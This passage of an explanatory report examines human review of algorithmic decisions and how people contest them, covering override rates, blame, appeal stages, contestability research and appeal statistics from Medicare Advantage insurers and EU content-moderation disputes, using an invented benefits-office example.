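Even without bad targets, staff who spend all day checking software may lose interest in finding its mistakes. Faas and colleagues examined this problem through work design, the branch of organisational psychology that studies how tasks and responsibilities affect employees. Participants who had checked an AI's marking then designed paper models of a better screen. They wanted to understand their role, see how the AI reached its marks, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI.

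The researchers combined these wishes with SMART, an existing model of good work (stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands), to derive twelve design considerations. The workshops show what reviewers would like, but the researchers did not test whether the new screens would help them catch more errors. The participants also understood university marking well, and the results did not affect anyone's ability to pay rent.

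Improving the conditions in which staff review a system's output costs money. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes one simple tool that supported caseworkers' own reasoning and led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for its proper use. Adding a second reviewer is another expensive improvement. The EDPS distinguishes between a colleague who checks the first person's decision and one who judges the case without knowing that decision. The second arrangement avoids the influence of the first opinion, but using it for every claim would double the benefits office's review hours.

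### What a low override rate can show

Managers and auditors often measure how frequently staff depart from the software's recommendations because the figure is easy to obtain. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. According to the EDPS, this rate may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged.

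The override rate doesn't show how well staff review decisions, because good and bad reviewers can have the same rate, as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did. Imagine two teams that each review 100,000 outputs, of which 5,000 are wrong. Each team overrides 5,000 outputs, so both agree with the software 95% of the time. The first team overrides exactly the wrong outputs and leaves no errors. The second picks its 5,000 at random, so on average it corrects 250 errors and adds 4,750, which leaves 9,500 wrong decisions.

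A low override rate is informative when an auditor also has a separate estimate of the software's error rate. If 5% of outputs are wrong and staff override only 0.5%, they can correct at most 10% of the errors. The share of errors that staff correct cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the software errs in only 0.5% of cases, an override rate of 0.5% could be ideal.

It is also hard to tell from the override rate why staff agree with the system. In a Polish job centre where the manager prohibited overrides, a rate near zero would have shown that advisers obeyed the manager, whatever they thought of the system's categories. A sudden change in the rate is easier to interpret. If overrides halve in the month an office introduces a speed target, and the software and the mix of claims have stayed the same, the target is the likely cause.

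### Oversight beyond the single case

Each override corrects only one decision, however well staff review individual claims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three layers of oversight. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| Layer | Who does it | What she looks at | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | One output before it takes effect | Override it |
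| Systemic | Analyst | Overrides and errors over weeks or months | Have the software, the form or the training changed |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Complaints, legal duties and the vendor's contract | Require the office or the vendor to make the change |

A caseworker who notices the cleaner's two paydays can save her claim. An analyst who sees 60 overrides with the same reason can trace them to an error in the vendor's calculation, but only if caseworkers record the reason. When the override form is too long, caseworkers leave wrong decisions in place and the analyst cannot see the pattern. If the vendor refuses to fix the calculation, the analyst needs someone with the power to enforce the contract.

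The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of specialists from fields including computer science, psychology and law. It is a proposal, not an experiment, so it gives no estimate of how many errors the additional layers would prevent. Under its definition, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a reviewer present is not enough. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the agency to do so.

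### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, which the EDPS quotes, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Adensamer and colleagues point out that office staff usually have no say in whether their employer adopts decision software, yet are still responsible for the decisions they make with it. Their employer may also expect them to decide faster than before. To make such mismatches visible, the researchers developed guidelines and a digital tool that employers and works councils can use to map who is responsible for introducing, using and evaluating a system.

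Blaming the operator is sometimes justified, but an inquiry that looks no further can leave the next operator in the same position. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching television on her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers paid attention.

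Suppose a newspaper reports the cleaner's wrongful refusal, and the benefits office replies that a caseworker approved the refusal. The reply would be true without showing who was at fault. If the caseworker had ten minutes, both pay dates on her screen and clear permission to override the system, she should answer for overlooking the dates. If she had 30 seconds and a summary without the dates, even a careful colleague would probably have made the same decision, and the managers who set up the review should answer for it.

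## How an affected person contests a decision

If the caseworker confirms the mistaken refusal, the hotel cleaner in the invented example has to contest it herself. She won her appeal by sending in her payslips, but an appeal has several stages, and people can get stuck at any of them.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons, get reasons but no evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a forum that has no clear standards, or win and see nothing corrected. The table adds two more stages, notice and a fresh decision, and applies all seven to the cleaner.

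| Stage | What the cleaner needs | What could stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter telling her that the office refused her claim and that software played a part | The letter goes to an old address, or leaves out the software |
| Reasons | The rule and the figure behind the refusal | "Income above the limit", with no figure |
| Evidence | Her wage record and the calculation | The vendor calls the calculation confidential |
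| Forum | Someone who has to hear her appeal | She misses a short deadline while looking for her payslips |
| Standard of proof | To know what she must show | The office expects her to prove that the software malfunctioned |
| Fresh decision | A reviewer who can recalculate her income | The reviewer runs the same software again |
| Remedy | Her arrears and a corrected calculation | She gets the arrears, but the office refuses her again in the next month with two paydays |

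Losses at each stage add up. If the office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 80% of those who reach each of the seven stages get past it, only about 210 obtain a remedy. If the office's letters were so clear that nobody failed at the second stage, the number would rise to about 262, and most people would still fail at another stage.

### Where appeals get stuck

People rarely object to software they don't know about. If council staff secretly paste case notes into ChatGPT, as some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described, a parent has no reason to ask whether ChatGPT's summary left something out.

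Even people who know that an automated system was used in their case often can't get the evidence they need to contest the decision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 public disputes over AI systems and how the organisations responded. Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set budgets under Medicaid, America's public health insurance for people with low incomes, was a trade secret. Teachers in Houston also couldn't at first examine the model that rated their work, because it was kept secret.

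Organisations may also dispute where a person can contest a decision. After an algorithm cut many Arkansas residents' hours of home care, the state argued that they had to complete its own appeals process before they could sue. A court rejected the argument, but the residents had to spend time and money answering it before anyone considered their care.

A person who can't yet prove a mistake may still have good reason to suspect one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) therefore distinguishes evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. If the cleaner tells the office that her employer pays her every four weeks, that should be enough for a review, and her payslips should be enough to overturn the decision. An office that demands the payslips before it will review a decision will miss appeals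 from people who have a good case but poor records.

A reviewer who has the whole file may still be unable to make a fresh decision. The second Cigna doctor had van Terheyden's records, but the rule the doctor applied made them useless. The remedy may also be too narrow, as when Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut their hours and other people's.

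### Who goes without money during the appeal

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered the harm of going without money during an appeal. The case concerned New York City residents whose welfare payments officials had stopped or planned to stop. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had ended. The Court held that the Constitution entitled them to a hearing beforehand, because an eligible person could otherwise lose the means to live while waiting. Having to look for food and shelter would also make it harder to contest the decision.

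The Court's requirements correspond to several stages in the table. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, and be able to speak in person and question the witnesses against her. The person who decides must not have taken part in the original decision, and must state the reasons and evidence for the new one. The recipient may bring a lawyer, but the state doesn't have to provide one.

Continuing to pay people while they appeal costs the office money. Suppose 100 people appeal against the loss of a benefit of $500 a month, each appeal takes four months, and 60 of them turn out to be entitled to the money. If the office stops paying, those 60 people each go without $2,000 until they win. If it keeps paying, it gives the other 40 a total of $80,000, which it may never get back. Justice Hugo Black warned in his dissent that governments would respond to the rule by investigating new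 applicants for longer before paying them. Delay also saves the office money in the short run if payments stop, but benefits claimants with weak cases if payments continue.

*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit. The cleaner has just applied, so she has no payment to continue. The office would have to make her an interim payment to give her the same protection. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court also declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because eligibility did not depend on financial need.

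### Contesting a decision and changing one's circumstances

People who get an unwelcome decision can contest it by arguing that it was wrong and that the organisation should change it. The alternative, called recourse, is to accept the decision and change one's own circumstances to get a different result next time, for example by paying off a debt before applying for another loan.

Many organisations try to serve both purposes with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the person's data that would have changed the output. The benefits office might tell the cleaner, "If you had earned $300 less last month, you would have qualified." This describes the software accurately but is bad advice, because she might turn down shifts to get under the limit and lose wages because of a calculation that should never have counted against her.

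The two purposes also require different information. Telling a job applicant that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger is useless as recourse, but it could be excellent evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that the organisation has an incentive to choose explanations that don't expose its mistakes. Checking for discrimination can take many explanations, because software might treat white women and Black men fairly but reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man. Three characteristics can be changed in seven combinations, and ten can be changed in 1,023.

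### What makes a decision wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines more precisely what a person claims when she contests a decision. It compares three things, shown here for a bank that lends only to people likely to repay.

- The true answer, *y*, is whether the applicant would in fact repay.
- The warranted decision is to lend if *p(x)*, the real probability of repayment for someone with her true characteristics *x*, is above the bank's threshold.
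- The actual decision is to lend if the software's estimate of that probability, based on the characteristics the bank has on record, is above the threshold.

A loan refusal is "normatively contestable" if the applicant would have repaid, and "epistemically contestable" if her true characteristics met the bank's threshold for a loan. Suppose the bank requires at least an 80% chance of repayment. One applicant's true characteristics give her an 85% chance, but the software estimates 75% because the bank's records include a debt she has already paid off. She can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds. Another applicant's characteristics give her a 70% chance, and the software estimates this correctly. The bank has followed its standard, but the refusal is still a mistake, and normatively contestable, if she would have repaid.

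Both definitions take the bank's goals as given, so they don't cover complaints that the threshold is too high or that banks should not consider a certain characteristic at all.

### Why an explanation can miss the error

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have lent to her if she earned $10 more a month. She may reply that two people with almost the same income should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be lending to the hypothetical person with the higher income. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such an explanation, combined with the belief that similar people deserve the same result, shows only that the software makes a mistake in some case close to the applicant's. That belief may also be wrong, since a bank can reasonably lend to someone aged 18 and refuse a nearly identical applicant aged 17.

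They reach similar conclusions about two other popular kinds of explanation, one that estimates whether each characteristic raises or lowers the output and one that finds a set of characteristics that nearly guarantees it. An applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score has good reason to suspect a fault, but the fault may not have affected her refusal.

Some errors are in the data a model receives rather than in the model itself. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. The cause could be a clerical mistake, old data or a wrong formula. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it mentioned that ratio and Aisha then worked out that hers was already low enough. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

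Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is a wrong entry in the person's data that changes the output when corrected. The cleaner's case is close to this, since each recorded payment was correct but the monthly total was wrong.

The second is relevant information that the software never considered. A student whom a detection program flags for cheating might submit earlier drafts of her essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but they assume that the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. Appeals officers often won't, so the proof is a reason to let people submit evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that every appeal will improve decisions.

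The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that predict repayment equally well, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would accept her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision is warranted, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This seems a good reason to review her application but a weak one for reversing the refusal, since most of the models agree with it. Disagreement between models would not help the cleaner, because software with fixed rules makes the same mistake every time.

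### Evidence in 168 legal disputes

Stewart examined 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 to find out whether access to evidence matters in practice. The disputes were over hiring, housing, health care, benefits and other decisions involving algorithms. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or injunction, a regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000. The table leaves out 48 disputes still in progress.

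| Access to evidence | Resolved disputes | Successful challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 (88%) |
| Partial | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

Explanations seemed to make no difference to whether a challenge succeeded. Among challengers who had evidence, 34 of 36 succeeded when the organisation had given a detailed explanation, and 33 of 35 when it had given none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

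The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by America's employment-discrimination agency over software that rejected older applicants. The agency could compare the software's outputs across applicants. According to its complaint, one applicant had applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could not check how a commercial risk score used at his sentencing had weighed the facts about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the score's use in 2016.

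These figures do not show that people would win more often if they got more evidence. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove, and that people with strong cases may both obtain evidence and win. Challengers won 85% of the resolved disputes, so the collection is clearly very different from ordinary appeals. One researcher did all the coding, and one of the paper's tables lists 120 resolved disputes while another lists 121.

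Stewart's measure of access is also a problem because it made well-prepared challengers more likely to count as having evidence. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the software, and as having none if their claim was vague. At least three of the failures without evidence, all disputes with Uber or Lyft, have another explanation in Stewart's own list. The challengers had to use private arbitration instead of a court, so better evidence might not have helped.

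Stewart also argues that evidence isn't enough where the law shields the organisation. All six disputes with online platforms failed despite full access, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. But the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under anti-terrorism law, based on the complaint, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The general point is still reasonable, since a claimant with perfect evidence loses if the law gives her no claim.

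Regardless of these success rates, the best argument for access is that the cleaner can't show that the office has her income wrong unless she knows which figure it has.

### Designing a process that people can use

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that individuals should have a right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. They classify procedures in two ways. The first is whether a procedure sets precise rules, such as an answer within 30 days, or open standards, such as an answer within a reasonable time. Precise rules are easier to use without a lawyer, but they may not fit an unforeseen problem. The second is whether it gives the person only a process or also a right to a certain result. A purely procedural right would let the cleaner put her case to someone, while a substantive one would oblige the office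 to pay her if her average earnings were below the limit.

*Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, groups proposals from earlier research into design features such as explanations, requests for human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also recommends practices for developers, including quality checks after launch. Its definition of contestability, which Huang and Grote quote, covers protection against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust" decision-making. Huang and Grote prefer to limit the term to one person's challenge to one decision, because that person needs different information from someone judging whether an organisation should use the software at all.

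Stewart proposes letting people test the software themselves. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data. In an invented example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator, but Maria would not win automatically.

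Huang and Grote also favour limiting the number of queries, because unlimited queries could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. A layperson may not know what to test, so Huang and Grote suggest that a caseworker help, which would make the process more useful but more expensive. An organisation might also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as in the emissions-testing frauds that Stewart mentions. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests. Neither paper tests these proposals on real appeals.

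If the invented benefits office printed the monthly income and the payment dates in every refusal letter, claimants could notice the double count themselves. This would be simpler and cheaper than a testing tool, and claimants would not have to guess which figure to change.

### A person on the deciding team

People may accept a decision more readily if a person took part in making it. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers, then asked 223 online participants to judge a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, software alone decided whether to send the owner a warning; in the other, the software flagged the property and a civil servant decided.

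Participants rated a civil servant working with software as more able and more benevolent than software alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that they also saw more integrity in this arrangement and thought the process was fairer. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence rating was −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, so both ratings were negative. Whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities did not detectably affect how much integrity participants saw in it.

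Some earlier studies found no clear preference for adding a person. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this is because the person in those studies mostly supervised the software, while the civil servant in their own experiment made the decision. The experiment measured reactions to a written scenario, and it tested a person who decides before the warning goes out, not one who hears an appeal. We also can't tell from it whether the civil servant would make fewer mistakes. This matters because an organisation could make its process seem fairer by adding a member of staff who approves everything.

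### Aziz Huq's case for audits instead of individual appeals

In the Psyche article *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against relying on individual appeals. His first reason is that human review often makes predictions worse. He cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work, which compared experts' judgement with simple statistical formulas.

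His second reason is that better-off people are more likely to appeal. In 2020, exam bodies in Britain and elsewhere cancelled exams because of the pandemic and estimated students' grades instead. Suppose the estimates favoured rich schools. Wealthy families would be more likely to appeal against grades that were too low, and their children would keep any that were too high. Some would also appeal against correct grades and persuade a reviewer to raise them. Appeals could therefore increase both inequality and the number of errors.

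Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated system, and enforce it through mandatory audits or an ombudsman. Auditors would examine the overall error rate and who bears the errors, and designers would have to justify their choices.

Whether appeals harm the people who don't use them depends partly on what the organisation hands out. Suppose the invented office wrongly refuses 1,000 people who have help with forms and 1,000 who don't. If 400 of the first group and 100 of the second appeal, and all of them win, the number of wrong refusals falls from 2,000 to 1,500. Both groups are better off, but people without help now make up 60% of those still wrongly refused, up from half. With university places the result can be worse, because each student who wins a higher grade may take a place from someone who did not appeal. Huq's objection is therefore stronger for exam grades than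 for benefits, unless the benefits budget is fixed.

Huq's point about human review also applies better to some appeals than others. Meehl's comparison concerned predictions, and a reviewer who predicts a student's exam grade may well do worse than a formula. The cleaner's appeals officer has to establish what she earned, and he has payslips that were not available to the software. Huq's own example of Michigan's unemployment system also suggests that human review can help. The system automatically accused people of fraud in 40,195 cases between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of these accusations were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% were false. That rate is still terrible, and staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but the figures are hardly evidence that people made the software worse.

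Audits also leave individuals without a remedy. Stewart points out that an applicant can't overturn her own rejection with a finding that a tool disadvantages her group by some percentage. Audits like those in New York and the Netherlands can miss wrong decisions. An auditor might never examine four-week pay unless someone like the cleaner complained.

Some of the inequality comes from how hard it is to appeal. Stewart suggests publicly funded testing services and standard tests that run automatically on request. These would help people who know they can ask, but probably not those who never open the letter. Huq is right that an organisation should not rely on complaints to find its errors, but a later audit won't help the cleaner pay this month's rent. The office needs both appeals and audits, and it should treat appeals as a biased sample of its mistakes, especially since usually only a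 small minority of people appeal.

### Challenges by groups

People who challenge a system together can share the cost of lawyers and experts, and a win may also help people who could not have challenged it alone. Pi and colleagues found that groups often start by contesting one harmful decision and go on to question the system behind it. These groups include unions, campaign groups, professional associations and the people directly affected.

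Groups face much of the same resistance as individuals. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a collective lawsuit that employment-discrimination law didn't apply to it because employers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected that argument, but the case is ongoing. Disputes ended within a year when the harm was obvious, everyone knew who had caused it and a replacement was cheap. In 2020, for example, the British government dropped the grading algorithm for A-levels, the exams that decide university entry. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented public disputes, so their study doesn't show how often group challenges succeed.

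The Idaho Medicaid dispute, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, shows how persistent a group may need to be. When the state claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret, the plaintiffs argued that the state had denied them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts to their care. Their challenge led to a court-mandated replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state had still not fully implemented it fourteen years after the dispute began.

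## What appeal figures show and what they hide

An organisation usually has two figures about its appeals: the number received and the overturn rate, which is the share of decided appeals that change the original decision. Neither figure measures the error rate, because people choose whether to appeal and the officers who decide appeals also make mistakes. A low number of appeals therefore does not show that decisions are good, nor does a high overturn rate show that they are bad.

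### From 3,000 wrong refusals to 240 corrections

Each year the invented benefits office refuses 20,000 of its 100,000 claims after its caseworkers' reviews, and 3,000 of those refusals are wrong. Suppose 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80% of those win. Suppose also that 2% of the rightly refused claimants appeal, and 5% of those win because an appeals officer makes a mistake.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
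|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals | 300 | 340 | 640 |
| Overturned | 240 | 17 | 257 |
| Still refused | 2,760 | 16,983 | 19,743 |

The office sees only the last column. It overturned 257 of 640 appealed refusals, or about 40%, but the true error rate among all refusals is 15%. A campaigner who applied the 40% to all refusals would estimate 8,000 wrongful refusals instead of the actual 3,000. A manager who cited the fact that only 3.2% of refused claimants appeal would be just as misleading, since 92% of the wrongful refusals were never reversed. The appeals officers also got 77 of the 640 appeals wrong, rejecting 60 good ones and accepting 17 bad ones.

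The overturn rate depends on five quantities. Let *r* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* and *b* the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, and *w* and *v* the shares of those appeals that succeed. Then

overturn rate = [*raw* + (1 − *r*)*bv*] / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*].

The office knows the overturn rate and the overall appeal rate, which is the denominator of the overturn rate. These two figures aren't enough to work out the five unknown ones, so very different offices can publish similar appeal statistics.

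| Invented office | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,000 | 640 | 40% | 2,760 |
| Clearer letters: 30% of the wrongly refused appeal | 3,000 | 1,240 | 59% | 2,280 |
| Harsher appeals officers: only 20% of good appeals succeed | 3,000 | 640 | 12% | 2,940 |
| Fewer errors, and only 0.5% of the rightly refused appeal | 1,000 | 195 | 44% | 920 |

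The clearer letters triple the number of wrong refusals that the office corrects, but they make both of its published figures look worse. A bonus tied to a low overturn rate would therefore reward a manager more for hiring harsher appeals officers than for making the letters clearer.

Appeals also reveal almost nothing about mistakes in people's favour. In the earlier example, 4,900 wrong decisions remained after review. If 3,000 of them were wrongful refusals, the other 1,900 were payments to people who didn't qualify, and those people had no reason to appeal.

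The share of errors that reach an appeal can be far lower than in this example. According to the legal scholar Terry Carney, a tribunal dealt with about 0.05% (one in 2,000) of the unlawful debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Even if the tribunal had decided every case correctly, it would have directly corrected very few of the debts.

### Sampling refusals that nobody appealed

To find the missing errors, the office has to look at refusals that nobody appealed. Of these 19,360 refusals, 2,700 are wrong, although the office doesn't know that yet.

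1. An analyst draws 400 of them at random.
2. A caseworker who had no part in the refusals asks each claimant for payslips and decides the claim again, without seeing the first decision.
3. She should find about 56 wrong refusals, or 14%. With a sample of 400, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.
4. Applied to all 19,360, this gives somewhere between 2,000 and 3,400 wrongful refusals that nobody appealed.

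At 30 minutes per claim, the exercise would take 200 hours, or 13% of one caseworker's year. It would take longer if many claimants were slow to send their payslips, and claimants who never replied could bias the result. The office should also re-examine some decided appeals, both won and lost, to find out how often appeals officers make mistakes.

The HHS Office of Inspector General, a US federal watchdog, did something similar for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Investigators drew a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared the requests with Medicare's rules,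 and physicians read the medical records where the answer depended on clinical judgement.

An estimated 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Only 3% of all denials were both wrong in this sense and reversed within three months, so roughly ten out of every thirteen wrongful denials were still in place. When patients and providers appealed denials in 2014–2016, insurers overturned about 75% of them. The two results cover different years and types of denial, so they aren't strictly comparable, but 75% would probably have been far too high as an estimate of the error rate among all denials.

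Few people appealed, but insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that was appealed. The 13% figure is less certain than it looks, because the reviewers had only the records that insurers gave them and couldn't always tell whether an insurer was allowed to apply a stricter clinical test of its own. The government has since clarified the rules on such tests, so the figure may not describe denials today.

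### Medicare Advantage denials

The most complete recent figures come from the health-policy research organisation KFF, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed.

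That means about 9% of all denials ended in a reversal, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were at least partly wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unchallenged denials were justified, to 98%, if none were.

An overturned denial also doesn't always mean that someone at the insurer misjudged the file. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later. The patient still waited for treatment she was entitled to, so the denial was wrong by the standard used for the benefits office. But better forms are probably more likely to prevent this kind of error than better reviewers.

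One also cannot infer the quality of decisions from how often people appeal. In 2022, traditional Medicare, the public programme, required prior authorisation for only a few kinds of service, and KFF reports the results for each.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|
| Certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |

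The equipment figures suggest that when appeals are rare, the few people who appeal have strong cases. But outpatient services don't fit this pattern, because patients appealed less often over them than over ambulances and also won less often.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals. So at least 17% of the denials were reversed, about twice the share for Medicare Advantage as a whole. The Office was concerned about the 82% of denials that nobody appealed. Some of those patients probably needed the care too, but we can't tell how many from the 95% success rate of the appeals.

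naviHealth, whose case managers had targets tied to its length-of-stay algorithm, handled half of the nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. That is a good reason to investigate naviHealth's first decisions, but it isn't evidence about the algorithm, because these denials concerned whether patients could be admitted at all, not how long they could stay.

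Other kinds of care had much lower overturn rates. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* puts them at 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% to 86% depending on the insurer. The insurer at 14% may have made unusually good first decisions or been unusually reluctant to reverse wrong ones.

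KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the 2025 figures reported by the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. These insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. This does not show that the overturn rate fell from 80.7% in 2024, because the 2024 figure covers all insurers and includes urgent requests, while the 2025 average weights insurers by their number of members, not their number of appeals.

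The 2025 overturn rates were lower in two other insurance markets, at 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send any appeal they reject to an independent reviewer. Inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to read the first appeal more carefully. If so, a higher overturn rate may partly reflect a better appeals process.

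Insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded, but not how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none. None of these figures separates denials that involved software from those that didn't. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

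### Complaints about content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up content they reported. They can complain to the platform first, and can also go to an independent dispute body at no cost. These bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome. Maynard calls this rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate".

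But his breakdown by platform shows why that description is misleading. YouTube reversed 9.6% of its decisions on complaint, and the online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%. SHEIN may remove products too readily, or sellers may complain only when they have a good case. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions of users over manifestly unfounded complaints, so its low rate could partly reflect many bad complaints. It could also reflect overly strict reviewers. Telling these explanations apart would require examining a sample of decisions, including ones that nobody complained about.

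A success rate can also fall without any improvement in the original decisions. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by the organisation HateAid. In 2024, 24% of internal complaints about a platform's refusal to act succeeded, compared with only 7.2% in 2025. Even after HateAid had used every available remedy, platforms removed only 57% of the content it had reported as illegal. If HateAid was right about what was illegal, the falling success rate looks more like worse complaint handling than better moderation.

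Out-of-court disputes are far rarer. Maynard counted 14,989 in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Platforms may have lost many of these cases because they didn't provide the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the Centre, one of the bodies that decide these disputes, may find for the user by default if a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days. The Centre's 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 therefore support three very different rates.

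| What one counts | Decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions in the user's favour | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |
| Decisions overturned, where the Centre saw the content | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
| Decisions overturned after seeing the content, out of all decisions | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |

The 59% is the most informative figure about moderation quality, because the 7,378 default decisions don't show whether the platform was right. But it also depends on which content platforms send to the Centre. They rarely send any for suspended accounts, and the Centre overturned only 35% of the fewer than 150 suspensions it could review.

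The overall overturn rate also depends on the mix of disputes. Almost half of the decisions the Centre made after seeing the content concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and the Centre overturned 70% of those. Without them, the overturn rate would be 48% instead of 59%. The rate could therefore change a lot if campaign groups became more or less active on one subject, even if platforms moderated as before.

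In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report similar results from User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Winning often made little practical difference. Complainants got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms.

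### Who appeals and why others do not

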